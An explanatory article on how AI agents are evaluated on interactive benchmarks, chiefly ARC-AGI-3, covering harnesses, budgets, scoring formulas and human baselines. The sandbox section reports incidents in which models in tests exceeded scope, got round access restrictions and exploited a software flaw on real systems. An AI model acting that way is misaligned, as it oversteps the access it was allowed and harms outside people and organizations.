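# Evaluating and comparing AI agents on interactive benchmarks

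## What an agent's benchmark score consists of

A benchmark for artificial intelligence is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring attempts at them. On an interactive benchmark, the system being tested acts in a game, a website or a computer, sees what changed, and acts again until the run ends. In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra had two official scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, on one such benchmark, the puzzle-game collection ARC-AGI-3. Both appear in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a results page from ARC Prize, the nonprofit that builds the games and runs the tests.

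### A run, step by step

Many well-known AI tests are static, meaning that the model answers a question and a program compares the answer with a key. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the predecessors of ARC-AGI-3, work like this. The model receives a few pairs of colored grids that illustrate a hidden rule, along with another grid to transform, and returns an answer grid. In its testing policy, ARC Prize describes models on these two benchmarks as direct predictors from input to output.

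An interactive test replaces the single exchange with a loop. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* follows several real runs, including one in which Anthropic's Opus 4.7 plays a game called ka59. Opus 4.7 is the *model*, a trained neural network that produces text or actions. The game is the *environment*, the situation in which those actions take effect. On another benchmark, the environment might be a web shop or a computer with a broken program on it. The *harness*, which many authors call a scaffold, is the software between the model and the environment that determines what the model sees, carries out its actions and ends the run.

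A run begins when the harness sends a reset command and the game returns its opening frame, a grid of up to 64 by 64 cells in 16 possible colors. The harness converts the frame to text and assembles the context, which is everything the model will read before its next move: the new frame, a record of earlier moves with the model's replies, and a fixed prompt. The ARC Prize Foundation prints this prompt in its technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Its five short sentences give the aim of winning and the format for replies, but none of the game's rules.

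Models read and write text in *tokens*, units of roughly a short word, and providers charge by the token. The *context window* is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. Game grids fill it quickly, because a full frame has 4,096 cells and each cell takes up at least one token. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, which is enough for at most about forty full frames.

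The model now reasons, then replies with a move. How long it reasons depends partly on a setting called *reasoning effort*. According to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, the harness accepts either free text containing the name of an available move or a structured command containing exactly one move, and it prompts the model again if a structured command is invalid. The move counts as one *action*, a step that affects the environment. The model's internal reasoning does not count as an action, however long it is.

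The game advances and returns a new frame and a status (still running, won or over), and the harness builds the next context. This repeats until the model wins the last level or hits a limit. ARC Prize stops a model once it has taken five times the human number of actions on a level. The last component is the *grader*, the program, model or person that decides whether the task was solved. In ARC-AGI-3, the grader is a program that uses the levels completed and the actions taken. Grading takes more care in other benchmarks. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from Anthropic, gives the example of a flight-booking system that announces a reservation at the end of its run. The grader has to check whether the reservation exists in the database.

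An *agent* is a model together with a harness. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026), a study of AI systems on medical tasks, treats an agent's score as a property of the pair. A static test can come close to testing a model by itself, but an interactive test cannot, because the model would receive no frames without a harness.

### Why early mistakes carry forward

Opus 4.7 won level 1 of ka59 in 37 actions despite misreading the controls. It treated a click as teleporting the active character, and the level could still be won that way. Level 2 required the player to match shapes and push them. Opus kept clicking targets to "fill" them, never recovered, and scored 2.04% on the game.

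In an interactive run, an error changes the situation the model faces next and stays in the history it reads, whereas a wrong answer on a static test doesn't change the next question. An error also affects what the model finds out. For example, a model convinced that clicking causes teleporting in a game has little reason to try pushing. More generally, Anthropic writes that mistakes by agents "can propagate and compound" over many turns.

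A system that is right 99% of the time will answer about 99 of 100 separate questions correctly. If a task instead needs 100 correct steps in a row, mistakes can't be repaired, and each step succeeds independently with a 99% chance, the system finishes the task with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Real tasks fall somewhere between these cases, since agents notice some of their errors and some of the games have an undo move, although undoing a move doesn't correct the misreading that led to it.

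### Six inputs to one number

A score therefore has several inputs, which one can write as a function:

score = *f*(model, harness, budget, task set, scoring rule, tester)

Changing the model changes the score in the way most readers expect. OpenAI reports that, with the official harness, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3 and the later GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%.

Changing the harness can affect an agent's score as much as changing the model. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks, in the standardized SEAL harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects this and similar pairs from public leaderboards. A harness combines many design choices, so nobody can attribute the 9.5-point difference to any one of them from the leaderboard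 alone.

The budget limits the actions, time, tokens and money a run can use. If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions, ARC Prize ends the attempt after 50, so an agent that needs 60 gets no credit for the level. With a limit of 100, that agent would earn about 3% of the level's credit, because ARC-AGI-3 squares the ratio of human to agent actions. Reasoning effort is also part of the budget, because it governs how many tokens the model uses on each move. With the Standard harness, ARC Prize measured 17.5% for Astra at low effort and 62.7% at the maximum. The 99.9% score came from a third setting, high, so the two headline scores differ in effort as well as in harness.

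An agent's score also depends on the choice of tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private set, hidden games that ARC Prize sends to model providers only during testing. With the same harness, it scored 13.3% on the 25 public games. ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as materially easier, but its testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones. Sol's two results fit the paper's description, but they come from one model.

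The same run can receive different scores under different scoring rules. *Harness-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office-style workflows, describes a run in which an agent cleans up sales data. The agent passes three of the task's four parts but fails the report, which is worth 0.21, so the run earns 0.79 with partial credit. A benchmark that requires every part to pass would give the same run zero. Harness-Bench's safety rule would also have set the score to zero if the agent had tampered with a protected file.

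The tester is the least obvious entry on the list, but it affects the score because the other five are never fully specified. The tester has to decide what to do when a provider's server times out halfway through a game, or whether to repeat a run that looks odd. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* counts tasks as incorrect when a model fails to produce the full output. If an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and returns nothing on 10 because of a server fault, it scores 60% under this rule, but a tester who excluded the ten would report 67%. Whoever reports the results also chooses which to publicize. ARC Prize lists both of Astra's results, while OpenAI's announcement highlighted the 99.9%, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026).

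Even with all six inputs fixed, a second run can give a different score because a model's outputs vary from run to run. The inputs' effects also can't be measured separately and added up, because they depend on one another. Wang and colleagues ran five models in each of five harnesses on 107 medical tasks and found no harness that was best for every model and task, so a harness's effect on the score depends on the model and the task. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) concludes that readers can interpret a score only alongside the configuration that produced it.

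### Three questions a reader may bring

Zhang and colleagues observe that people interpret the same benchmark score in three ways. Papers comparing models treat it as a measure of the model, others use it to gauge the field's progress, and people deciding what to deploy treat it as a measure of the agent. The researchers consider only the last interpretation well defined for current scores, and say the other two require testers to separate the model's contribution from the harness's.

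To find out which model is more capable, a tester has to hold everything except the model fixed. ARC Prize designed its Standard harness for this purpose. It gives every provider's model the same minimal interface and keeps only the notes the model writes. Astra scored 62.7% with this harness, but that result is specific to the interface. Because the harness discards private reasoning, a model that loses more from this than its rivals do will rank lower than it would with a harness that keeps the reasoning.

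A company choosing a coding assistant buys a model, a harness and a price together, so the useful comparison runs each product as its maker ships it, on work like the company's own. Astra's 99.9% score comes closer to this because the Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features for keeping reasoning and condensing long histories. It still isn't a product test, because ARC Prize by default gives models no extra tools such as code execution or web search, and its puzzle games, at $18,817 a run, are unlike most customers' work.

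Measuring the field's progress requires keeping the tasks, harness and scoring rule fixed while the models change. When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best of the four frontier models on the official leaderboard, Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Six months later Astra scored 62.7%, also with a minimal interface. Comparing the 0.50% with the 99.9%, which was achieved with a different harness, would credit the models with a gain that came partly from the harness. ARC Prize also changed the scoring rule after launch. It changed the human baseline from the second-best tester on each level to the median tester, and raised the cap on credit for beating that baseline. These changes can raise the score of an identical run but can't lower it.

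Benchmarks can also become saturated. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a provider adapter by December 2026, so the games cannot measure further improvement under that condition.

One score may not be enough to answer all three questions, or even the first. Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* that when Astra held the top score on ARC-AGI-3 in September, it was third on the intelligence ranking of the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis, five points behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1.

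## How interactive reasoning benchmarks are designed

ARC-AGI-3 tests how well an agent copes with a game that nobody has explained to it, which is a narrower ability than a general intelligence ranking measures. The technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, divides this ability into four parts: exploring, building a model of how the game works, figuring out the goal, and planning a way to reach it while correcting the plan along the way. Most of the design rules exist to prevent other factors, such as knowledge of existing games, quick reactions and luck, from affecting the score.

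### The format

Each game is a series of levels that the player clears in order. The paper requires at least six levels, and the 25 public games have six to ten each. On every turn, the player sees the 64-by-64, 16-color grid, or a short sequence of grids if something moves across the screen, and then takes one action. Depending on the game, the available actions include up to five keys, an undo move and a click on any cell.

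ARC Prize wanted the difficulty to lie in reasoning, so it made the game turn-based and kept the controls few. Nothing in the game changes until the player acts. In a real-time game, a model with a good plan could lose to a faster model with a bad one, and the score would not distinguish slow replies from bad planning.

Because the prompt gives none of the rules, players also have to work out what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), a report on an early trial of the benchmark, describes the game ls20, in which the player moves around a map, changes a symbol in various ways and brings it to a matching object. A newcomer sees only colored shapes and has to find out which shape moves, that the symbol matters, what alters it and where it has to go. An agent with written instructions could skip nearly all of this. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on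 ARC-AGI-3*, human testers received the same short prompt and list of available actions as the models.

### What each design rule keeps out

The games may draw only on what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, which includes knowing that objects persist and collide, shapes have symmetries and insides, things fall and bounce, and some objects pursue goals. The designers allow no letters, numbers or recognizable pictures, and no conventions such as green for "go". If a game showed a key and a locked door, a model could guess the goal from the thousands of descriptions of such games in its training data, and a good score might reflect that prior knowledge more than the ability to learn. ARC Prize keeps the games' informal names private and publishes four-character codes like ls20, since a name could reveal the goal. The designers also try to avoid resemblance to existing video games,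 because these rules can't remove what a model already knows about mazes or sliding blocks.

The first level of every game is a tutorial, easy enough that a player pressing keys at random will sometimes win it. Without this level, a score of zero could mean that the agent never learned the controls, or that it learned them but couldn't plan.

Each game has several mechanics, or rules for how it responds to the player, and later levels combine those introduced earlier. The designers avoid games that use one mechanic on ever larger boards, because each level would take longer without giving the player anything new to understand, and the game would mostly measure stamina. Combining mechanics also exposes false beliefs that a player can hold and still pass an easy level, such as Opus 4.7's misreading of clicks in ka59.

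To check that the games differ from one another, ARC Prize compares programs that solve them. Suppose programs of length L(A) and L(B) solve games A and B, and a single program of length L(A,B) solves both. The designers consider the games probably too similar if

L(A,B) ≤ ½ × (L(A) + L(B))

Without a rule like this, a collection of games could repeat the same few ideas, and an agent that mastered one idea would get credit for every game that used it. The threshold is lenient, though. If two games each have a 500-line solution, they count as too similar only when a program of 500 lines or fewer can solve both. Two games whose solutions share 400 lines would need a joint program of about 600 lines, so they would pass.

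The last rule is that people must be able to solve every game. About ten members of the public tried each candidate, and ARC Prize considered only those that at least two of them completed on first sight. This separates games that are hard for AI from games that are impossible or badly made. *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the human score as 100%, but this means only that some people solved each game, not that a typical person can solve them all. All ten testers completed the public game r11l, while only 2 of 14 attempts at bp35 succeeded, though the ten best attempts at bp35 all cleared at least six of its nine levels.

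### Games that random search could beat

In July 2025, eight months before the launch, ARC Prize released three public games and opened a 30-day contest for agents. It tested eight of the twelve submissions on three hidden games, which decided the result. The winner, StochasticGoose, was a small neural network that learned to predict which actions would change the picture and favored those actions. In the public game vc33, it clicked nearly 350 times without effect before it learned which parts of the screen responded. The runner-up, Blind Squirrel, built a map of the screens it had seen and stopped trying actions that led back to earlier screens or changed nothing.

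| Agent | Method | Levels completed | Actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Random search guided by a neural network | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
| Blind Squirrel | Random search guided by rules | 13 | 109,108 | 6.71% |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | Search over a graph of screens | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% |
| Fluxonian | Language model with a small programming language | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% |

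StochasticGoose used about 14,000 actions for every level it completed, while level 6 of vc33, a long one, takes about 50. ARC Prize concluded that an agent could win a few of the preview games by brute force, trying enough actions without understanding anything. The agents' ranking also depended on the metric. Fluxonian completed fewer than half as many levels as Blind Squirrel but scored higher, because the score compares an agent's actions with a human's. ARC Prize still gave Blind Squirrel second place, and later decided to report games completed, levels completed and score separately.

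ARC Prize planned to cap the length of runs, because the searching agents had produced recordings of tens of gigabytes. It also began listing the valid actions in each game. The larger change was to test new games against random play during development.

In the first of these checks, a program plays up to 50,000 random steps and should not beat any level. It then plays up to a million and must not beat any level after the tutorial. Another million steps across all levels test for crashes and invalid screens, and replays of recorded wins and losses confirm that the same moves always produce the same result. ARC Prize found the commercial engine Unity too slow for this work, so it wrote its own game engine, aiming for 1,000 frames per second. At that speed, a million single-frame steps take about 17 minutes.

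A million steps of random play can still miss a winning route. If each attempt at a level lasts 100 steps, a million steps amount to 10,000 attempts. If random play wins the level once in 10,000 attempts on average, the probability that all 10,000 fail is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%.

The designers can also map the states a level can reach as a graph. Starting from the opening position, a program tries every valid action in each state it reaches and draws an arrow to the resulting state. If two routes lead to the same state, the program records that state only once. Once the graph is complete, the designers can calculate how likely a player is to win by choosing among the available actions with equal probability. The chance of winning from any state is the average, over its available actions, of the chances from the resulting states, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. If the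 graph is too large to finish, the designers can still bound this chance. Treating every unexplored state as a loss gives the lowest possible value, and treating every one as a win gives the highest.

ARC Prize says random play should solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. The paper's own example, the first level of ls20, exceeds this limit. Random play wins it once in 355 tries, so a random player has a better-than-even chance of clearing it within 250 attempts. The level is a tutorial, and the paper elsewhere accepts lucky wins on tutorials, but it states the limit without an exception.

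The checks guard against random play, but the agents that did best in the preview didn't play at random. Suppose a level requires four particular clicks in a row, on buttons of 16 cells each. A player clicking at random on the grid hits the right button about once in 256 tries and makes all four clicks in a row about once in 4.3 billion. An agent that has learned that only ten buttons respond will succeed about once in 10,000. The level passes the random-play check, but an agent that keeps trying those ten buttons will still eventually beat it. The scoring rule and the limit on actions per level protect the benchmark from this kind of search.

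### Public and hidden games

ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games on people, and the finished benchmark has 135. Of these, 25 are public. Another 55 form the semi-private set, which carries some risk of a leak. The remaining 55 form the private set for ARC Prize's competition, and very few partners have access to them.

Earlier game benchmarks often lacked this division. On its project page for *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize criticizes research on Atari games for lacking a truly hidden test set, producing agents that memorized pixels, and using scores that ignored efficiency. A program can easily beat a public game without any intelligence. To show this, ARC Prize released one that scores 100% on all 25 public *ARC-AGI-3* games by replaying recorded human moves.

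Hiding the test games is no longer enough by itself, because a developer can train on imitations. A model writes new tasks in the style of the public ones and attempts them, a program checks the answers, and the developer trains the model on the successful reasoning. After millions of repetitions, the model may have trained on so many similar tasks that a hidden one contains little that is new to it. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, by accident or on purpose. Its evidence is a passage in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly translated grids of numbers into the benchmark's colors, although the prompt mentioned neither the colors nor the benchmark. This strongly suggests that the model had met the format in training, but it doesn't show how much of the model's score came from that familiarity.

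The designers responded by making hidden games that use a wider range of mechanics, have limited overlap with the public ones, and require more steps of combined reasoning. The share of hidden material has also grown, from roughly one private task for every ten public ones in ARC-AGI-2 to more than four hidden games for every public one in ARC-AGI-3.

This makes imitation less useful, but it also makes the results harder to study. If a model does better on the public games than on the private ones, it may have seen the public games before, or those games may be easier, and researchers can't tell which from the difference in scores. Outside researchers can examine an agent's play in detail only on the public games, which the agent's makers could also have studied.

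### Work tasks and simulations

Puzzle games leave out most of what people use agents for. Many other benchmarks set work tasks in a terminal, a browser or a code repository. The agent receives written instructions and a computer, and the grader checks the finished work. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) converted more than 80 benchmarks to a common format in which each task has four parts. In a software repair task, for example, the instruction describes the bug, the environment is a computer with the faulty code on it, the test is a program that runs the repaired code, and the solution is a reference answer. From 6,627 tasks in 54 of these benchmarks, they selected 82 difficult ones after discarding many whose tests or instructions were broken. The best agent they tried, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the company's Codex harness, solved 28.0% of them. That result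 predates GPT-6 Astra.

Grading the end state allows any route to a correct result. A programmer can fix a bug in many ways, and a good test accepts all of them. The route doesn't affect the score, so an agent that runs 300 commands before finding the fix gets the same credit as one that finds it in ten, provided both stay within the budget.

Work tasks can test an agent's knowledge of a trade, which ARC-AGI-3 deliberately excludes. When Shi and colleagues examined 6,028 runs on hard tasks, the most common problems were wrong facts, faulty algorithms and code that failed hidden tests. An employer could learn little about any of these from a perfect record on puzzle games. But a failure on a finance task doesn't show whether the agent lacked knowledge of finance or the ability to handle an unfamiliar problem, and puzzle games separate the two much better. Work tasks also state the goal in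 the instruction, so they are a poor test of whether an agent can find one for itself.

A large collection of work tasks may contain less variety than its size suggests. Shi and colleagues found that a single common factor explained most of the variation in scores across the 54 benchmarks. They picked 12 benchmarks, and the ranking of models on each of the other 42 correlated at 0.7 or higher with the ranking on at least one of those 12. Tests of specialized skills, such as financial analysis, were harder to predict from the rest, but a difficult test could still be predictable. Adding another difficult coding benchmark to a comparison therefore provides less new information than adding one that requires a different ability.

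Open-ended simulations have no correct end state. In Vending-Bench, from Andon Labs, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. It orders stock, sets prices and pays daily fees, and is scored on how much the business is worth at the end. This can show whether an agent stays coherent over a long period and balances competing aims, for example by keeping cash in reserve for a slow month. Puzzle games with short levels and a fixed way to win test little of either. The score also has no natural maximum, so a simulation can still distinguish agents that would all score 100% on a set of puzzles.

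One weakness of the final balance is that it combines skill with luck. If two businesses start with the same sum and one grows by 2% a week while the other grows by 3%, the second is worth about two-thirds more after a year. Compounding magnifies early luck in the same way as skill. The designers also program how customers and suppliers behave, so a high balance may show that the agent found a quirk in the simulated market. In ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, a tester can locate a failure because each level has its own result.

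### Sandbox or live internet

Designers of work tasks must also decide how much of the real world the agent can reach. Shi and colleagues run their tasks in sandboxes, which are isolated computers whose contents the tester controls. Every run starts from the same state, and an agent that deletes the wrong files destroys only a copy. The ARC-AGI-3 games are also closed environments.

A sandbox contains only what its builders put there, whereas much real work involves searching a web full of outdated and contradictory pages. Web access exposes weaknesses that a closed test can miss. In the Harbor runs, Gemini models relied heavily on search and often replaced a correct initial answer with conflicting information from online sources. But live pages change, so two agents tested a month apart may face different tasks. An agent may also come across the test's answers online.

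An agent on the live internet can also affect people outside the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a security exercise run by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately gave it internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations. The safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models were off, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary use. The institute no longer provides internet access as standard in its cyber tests, as it did at the time.

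Similar problems arose in tests unrelated to hacking. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) described cases in which Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Southern (2026) reported that Anthropic judged the real-world impact of the cases it had identified to be minimal but suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations.

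A tester without live web access can give the agent saved copies of web pages instead. Forms submitted on these pages don't reach anyone, and every agent sees the same pages. But the agent can't find anything the tester didn't save, so a web-research score from saved pages measures an easier or at least a different task than one from the open web. Anyone comparing Anthropic's internal results from before and after the suspension has to account for that change as well as any change in the model.

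## Counting actions against a human baseline

In a closed environment such as an ARC-AGI-3 game, a tester can count every action an agent takes and compare the total with a person's on the same level. *Action efficiency* is the number of actions a player needs to solve an environment they haven't seen before, compared with a reference such as a human count. The count starts when the player first enters the environment, so it includes the actions taken to work out the rules as well as those that carry out the solution. Reasoning, tool calls and retries inside the model don't count, according to the technical paper *ARC-AGI-3*.

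Success rate is the share of tasks an agent solves, regardless of how it solves them. Token efficiency measures how much text the model processes to solve them, and cost converts that into money. Even when two agents have equal success rates, counting actions can rank them in the opposite order from counting tokens or cost. Suppose agent A clears a level in 10 actions after thinking for a million tokens, while agent B clears it in 40 actions using 20,000 tokens. A needed a quarter of B's actions, but at $10 per million tokens, A's solution cost $10 and B's cost 20 cents.

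### The case for counting actions

An intelligent system could use less data, time or computing, or take less risk. The paper uses the action count as a single measure of all of these, mainly to penalize blind trial and error. It calls this choice an "opinionated decision". If agents were ranked by success rate alone, StochasticGoose, the search agent that won the 2025 preview contest, would appear to understand the games best.

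An action count also measures how much experience an agent needed, which matters when each attempt takes a lot of time or money. A robot that learns to stack glasses in ten attempts is more useful than one that needs ten thousand, even if both end up equally good at it.

Actions are also easier than money to compare between people and machines, because a keypress counts as one action whoever makes it. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, but most of that pays for a person's time. The energy a brain uses during a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. GPT-6 Astra's run at maximum effort with the Provider Adapter harness cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 hidden games. That is about 25 times the testers' pay before bonuses, or several hundred thousand times the price of the electricity.

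An obvious objection to counting actions is that the score ignores computation. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) describes an ARC-AGI-3 agent designed to move as much work as possible into that uncounted computation. In one trial, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared the first level of ls20 in 12 actions when it received a picture and a description of the scene. When it could also write and run search programs, it needed 6. Each figure comes from a single run, but the mechanism is clear: a program can try thousands of routes in a simulated copy of the game, and the score counts only the route the agent finally plays.

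Planning doesn't add to a person's action count either, but people plan in their heads while being timed. ARC Prize's human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, and ARC Prize treats runs in which Astra could execute code as a different test condition.

An agent can't replace every action with computation, because it has to press an untried button to learn what it does. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) has data on where agents save actions. It compares 144 successful playthroughs of the 25 public games by people thinking aloud with published runs by language models in specialized harnesses. After a rule first took effect, people took 90.8 actions on average to recognize it, and agents took 24.4. After recognizing all the main rules, people took another 95.1 actions to finish a level, and agents took 49.2.

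Planning doesn't count as an action, which is a natural explanation for why the agents needed fewer actions to finish. It explains less of their lead in recognizing rules, though a model can also think longer about each thing it sees. Both gaps probably overstate the agents' advantage, because Liu and colleagues told their human participants that detailed commentary mattered more than speed, and the developers of the harnesses could study the public games beforehand.

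### From action counts to a score

ARC-AGI-3 scores agents by Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE, pronounced "ray"). It adapts a measure from robot navigation that gives credit for reaching the destination and for taking a short path. The calculation has four steps.

First, each completed level gets a score. If the human baseline for level *l* is *h* actions and the agent took *a*, then

S(*l*) = min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²)

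and a level the agent didn't complete scores zero. Without the square, an agent that took twice the human number of actions would keep half the credit, which ARC Prize considered too generous. With it, the agent keeps a quarter. The square is a choice about how much waste should cost, and it bites near the baseline as well: 12 actions on a 10-action level earn 69%.

Second, the level scores go into a weighted average in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on. This gives the easy early levels the least influence. Third, an environment cap limits the game's score to the weighted share of levels completed. For a game with *n* levels of which the agent completes the first *k*,

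E = min( (1 + … + *k*) / (1 + … + *n*), (1·S(1) + … + *n*·S(*n*)) / (1 + … + *n*) )

Last, the benchmark score is the plain mean of E over all the games.

Consider a game with five levels. (The real games have at least six, but the paper also uses five in its examples.) The agent matches the human baseline on levels 1 and 3, takes twice as many actions on levels 2 and 4, and never solves level 5.

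| Level (= weight) | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score | Weight × linear score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 0.25 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 50 | failed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total (weights: 15) | | | | 5.5 | 7 |

The environment score is 5.5/15, or 36.7%. The cap is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/15, or 66.7%, so it has no effect here. For the same actions, a linear score would give 7/15, or 46.7%, and a score that kept the weights but ignored efficiency would give the full 66.7%.

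Scoring each level separately keeps long levels from outweighing short ones. Five wasted actions add only 10% to the count on a level that takes people 50 actions, but they double it on a level that takes people 5. If ARC Prize added up the actions for the whole game, those five actions would affect the score equally on either level.

The paper gives two different caps on level scores. Its formula caps the ratio *h*/*a* at 1.15 and then squares it, which would allow a level score of 1.3225, but its text gives the maximum as 115%. The benchmark's documentation, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, squares the ratio first and then caps the level score at 1.15. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) uses the same order and identifies it as the implementation behind the official scorecards. So the maximum is 115%, which an agent reaches by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline.

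The difference matters when an agent makes up for a slow level with fast ones. For example, an agent might earn the maximum on levels 1 to 4 and face a baseline of 50 actions on level 5. It could then take up to 59 actions on level 5 and still score 100% for the game under the documented rule, or up to 83 under the paper's printed formula.

*Witness* (2026), a puzzle benchmark that borrows RHAE, notes that the environment cap prevents an agent from making up for an unfinished level with speed on other levels. If the agent in the table had earned 1.15 on each of its four completed levels, its weighted average would be 76.7%, and the cap would reduce it to 66.7%.

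Astra scored 99.9% on the hidden games, so it almost certainly finished every level. Each of the 55 games contributes at most 1.8 points to the total. Under the formula, failing only the last level of a ten-level game would lower the total by about a third of a point, and by more in a shorter game, but Astra lost only about a tenth of a point in all.

### The people behind the baseline

ARC Prize reports 458 participants in its human study, while the technical paper reports 486. Participants came to a testing center in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions, and the staff didn't mention ARC Prize or AI. Each person had one attempt at each game. They could restart the current level but couldn't return to a completed one. Staff asked them to wrap up an attempt after 20 minutes and stopped them at 30.

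Participants received about $130 for the session and $5 for each game they solved. They earned nothing extra for using few actions, although some restarted a level they had already worked out to solve it more efficiently. Similarly, the prompt for models tells them to win but doesn't mention that actions count. ARC Prize left out the sessions of a small group who clicked quickly through the games and gave up on the hard ones.

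The published records cover 342 attempts at the 25 public games. Solve rates vary widely, as these six games show:

| Game | Attempts | Finished all levels | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| tu93 | 13 | 9 | 69% |
| ls20 | 13 | 6 | 46% |
| ka59 | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| lp85 | 54 | 15 | 28% |
| sp80 | 12 | 2 | 17% |

Across all 25 games, 145 attempts (42%) succeeded. In 15 of the games, most attempts failed. Some failures came early. In cd82, two of the eleven players never got past level 2, while eight of the other nine finished the game. ARC Prize takes this pattern as a sign that a game is hard at the start rather than hard overall.

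The rule that at least two people must finish a game is a low bar when about ten try. If each of ten players had a 20% chance of finishing a game, the game would still pass about 62% of the time.

### Why the baseline moved

ARC Prize initially used the second-best player's action count as the baseline to filter out outliers, the technology news site The Decoder reported at the launch. Nearly a million scorecards on the public games then revealed two problems.

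One problem was that the baseline could depend on luck. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice before they could know which option was better, and those who chose wrong could no longer achieve the lowest action count. The second-best player, whose result set the baseline, had often guessed right, so everyone else had to guess right to match it. The other problem was that a player could beat the baseline by a wide margin on almost every level and still score below 100%, because points lost on one slow level could not be earned back on the others.

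According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), the April 14 revision changed the baseline to the median action count among players who completed the level and raised the cap on a level score from 100% to 115%. With an even number of players, the baseline is the higher of the two middle counts. If five people complete a level in 12, 16, 20, 30 and 45 actions, the old baseline is 16 and the new one is 20, so an agent that takes 20 actions now scores 100% instead of 64%.

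With the higher cap, an agent's fast levels can offset a slow one. An agent that comfortably beats the baseline on the first four levels of a five-level game but takes 25% more actions than the baseline on the last would score 98%, up from 88% under the old cap.

The new baseline makes no difference on levels that only two or three people finished, because the median player is then also the second-best. The two rules differ only when four or more people finish, which is more common on the early levels, and those carry the least weight. This may partly explain why the overall effect was small. ARC Prize put it at about half a percentage point for both people and AI.

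Comparing results from before and after the change still requires care, because ARC Prize also released new versions of several games on the same day. *Workspace Optimization* (2026), which tests an agent called DreamTeam on the revised games, treats results from the 2025 preview as coming from a different protocol.

### What a human score of 100% means

ARC Prize's human score of 100% is not the average tester's score, which OpenAI estimated at 48% from the official gameplay logs. OpenAI did not show its calculation, and it gave the figure in a post arguing that the official harness understated the ability of OpenAI's models, but one would expect a figure near 48% from the solve rates.

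Part of the shortfall comes from people who didn't finish, since they get no credit for the late levels, which have the largest weights. The baseline for each level includes only players who completed it. In sp80, only two of the twelve people who tried completed the final level, and the slower of them sets its baseline. An agent that matches that baseline has matched someone who did better than the other ten.

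The formula would keep the average below 100% even if everyone finished. If one player takes half the baseline number of actions on every level and another takes double, the first scores 100% for the game, because the environment cap removes the bonus, and the second scores 25%. Their average is 62.5%, although their action counts differ from the baseline by the same factor.

A critic writing on the forum site GreaterWrong as momom2 correctly points out that the paper never reports what an average person would score. This omission matters much more now that agents score in the same range as people. The critic also called the contrast between "100% human-solvable" and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the choice of metric guaranteed the result. That goes too far, because the gap between the best model's 0.50% at launch and 48% is still very large.

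Other benchmarks set the human baseline differently. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests a visual harness on ARC-AGI-3 and on a second collection, AI GameStore. The human baseline for each AI GameStore game is the median score among the people who played it. Because this includes people who did badly, "human level" is a lower standard than it would be if only finishers counted.

### Astra's action counts

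At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human finisher on 96.0% of levels. On average, it used 51.7% fewer actions per level.

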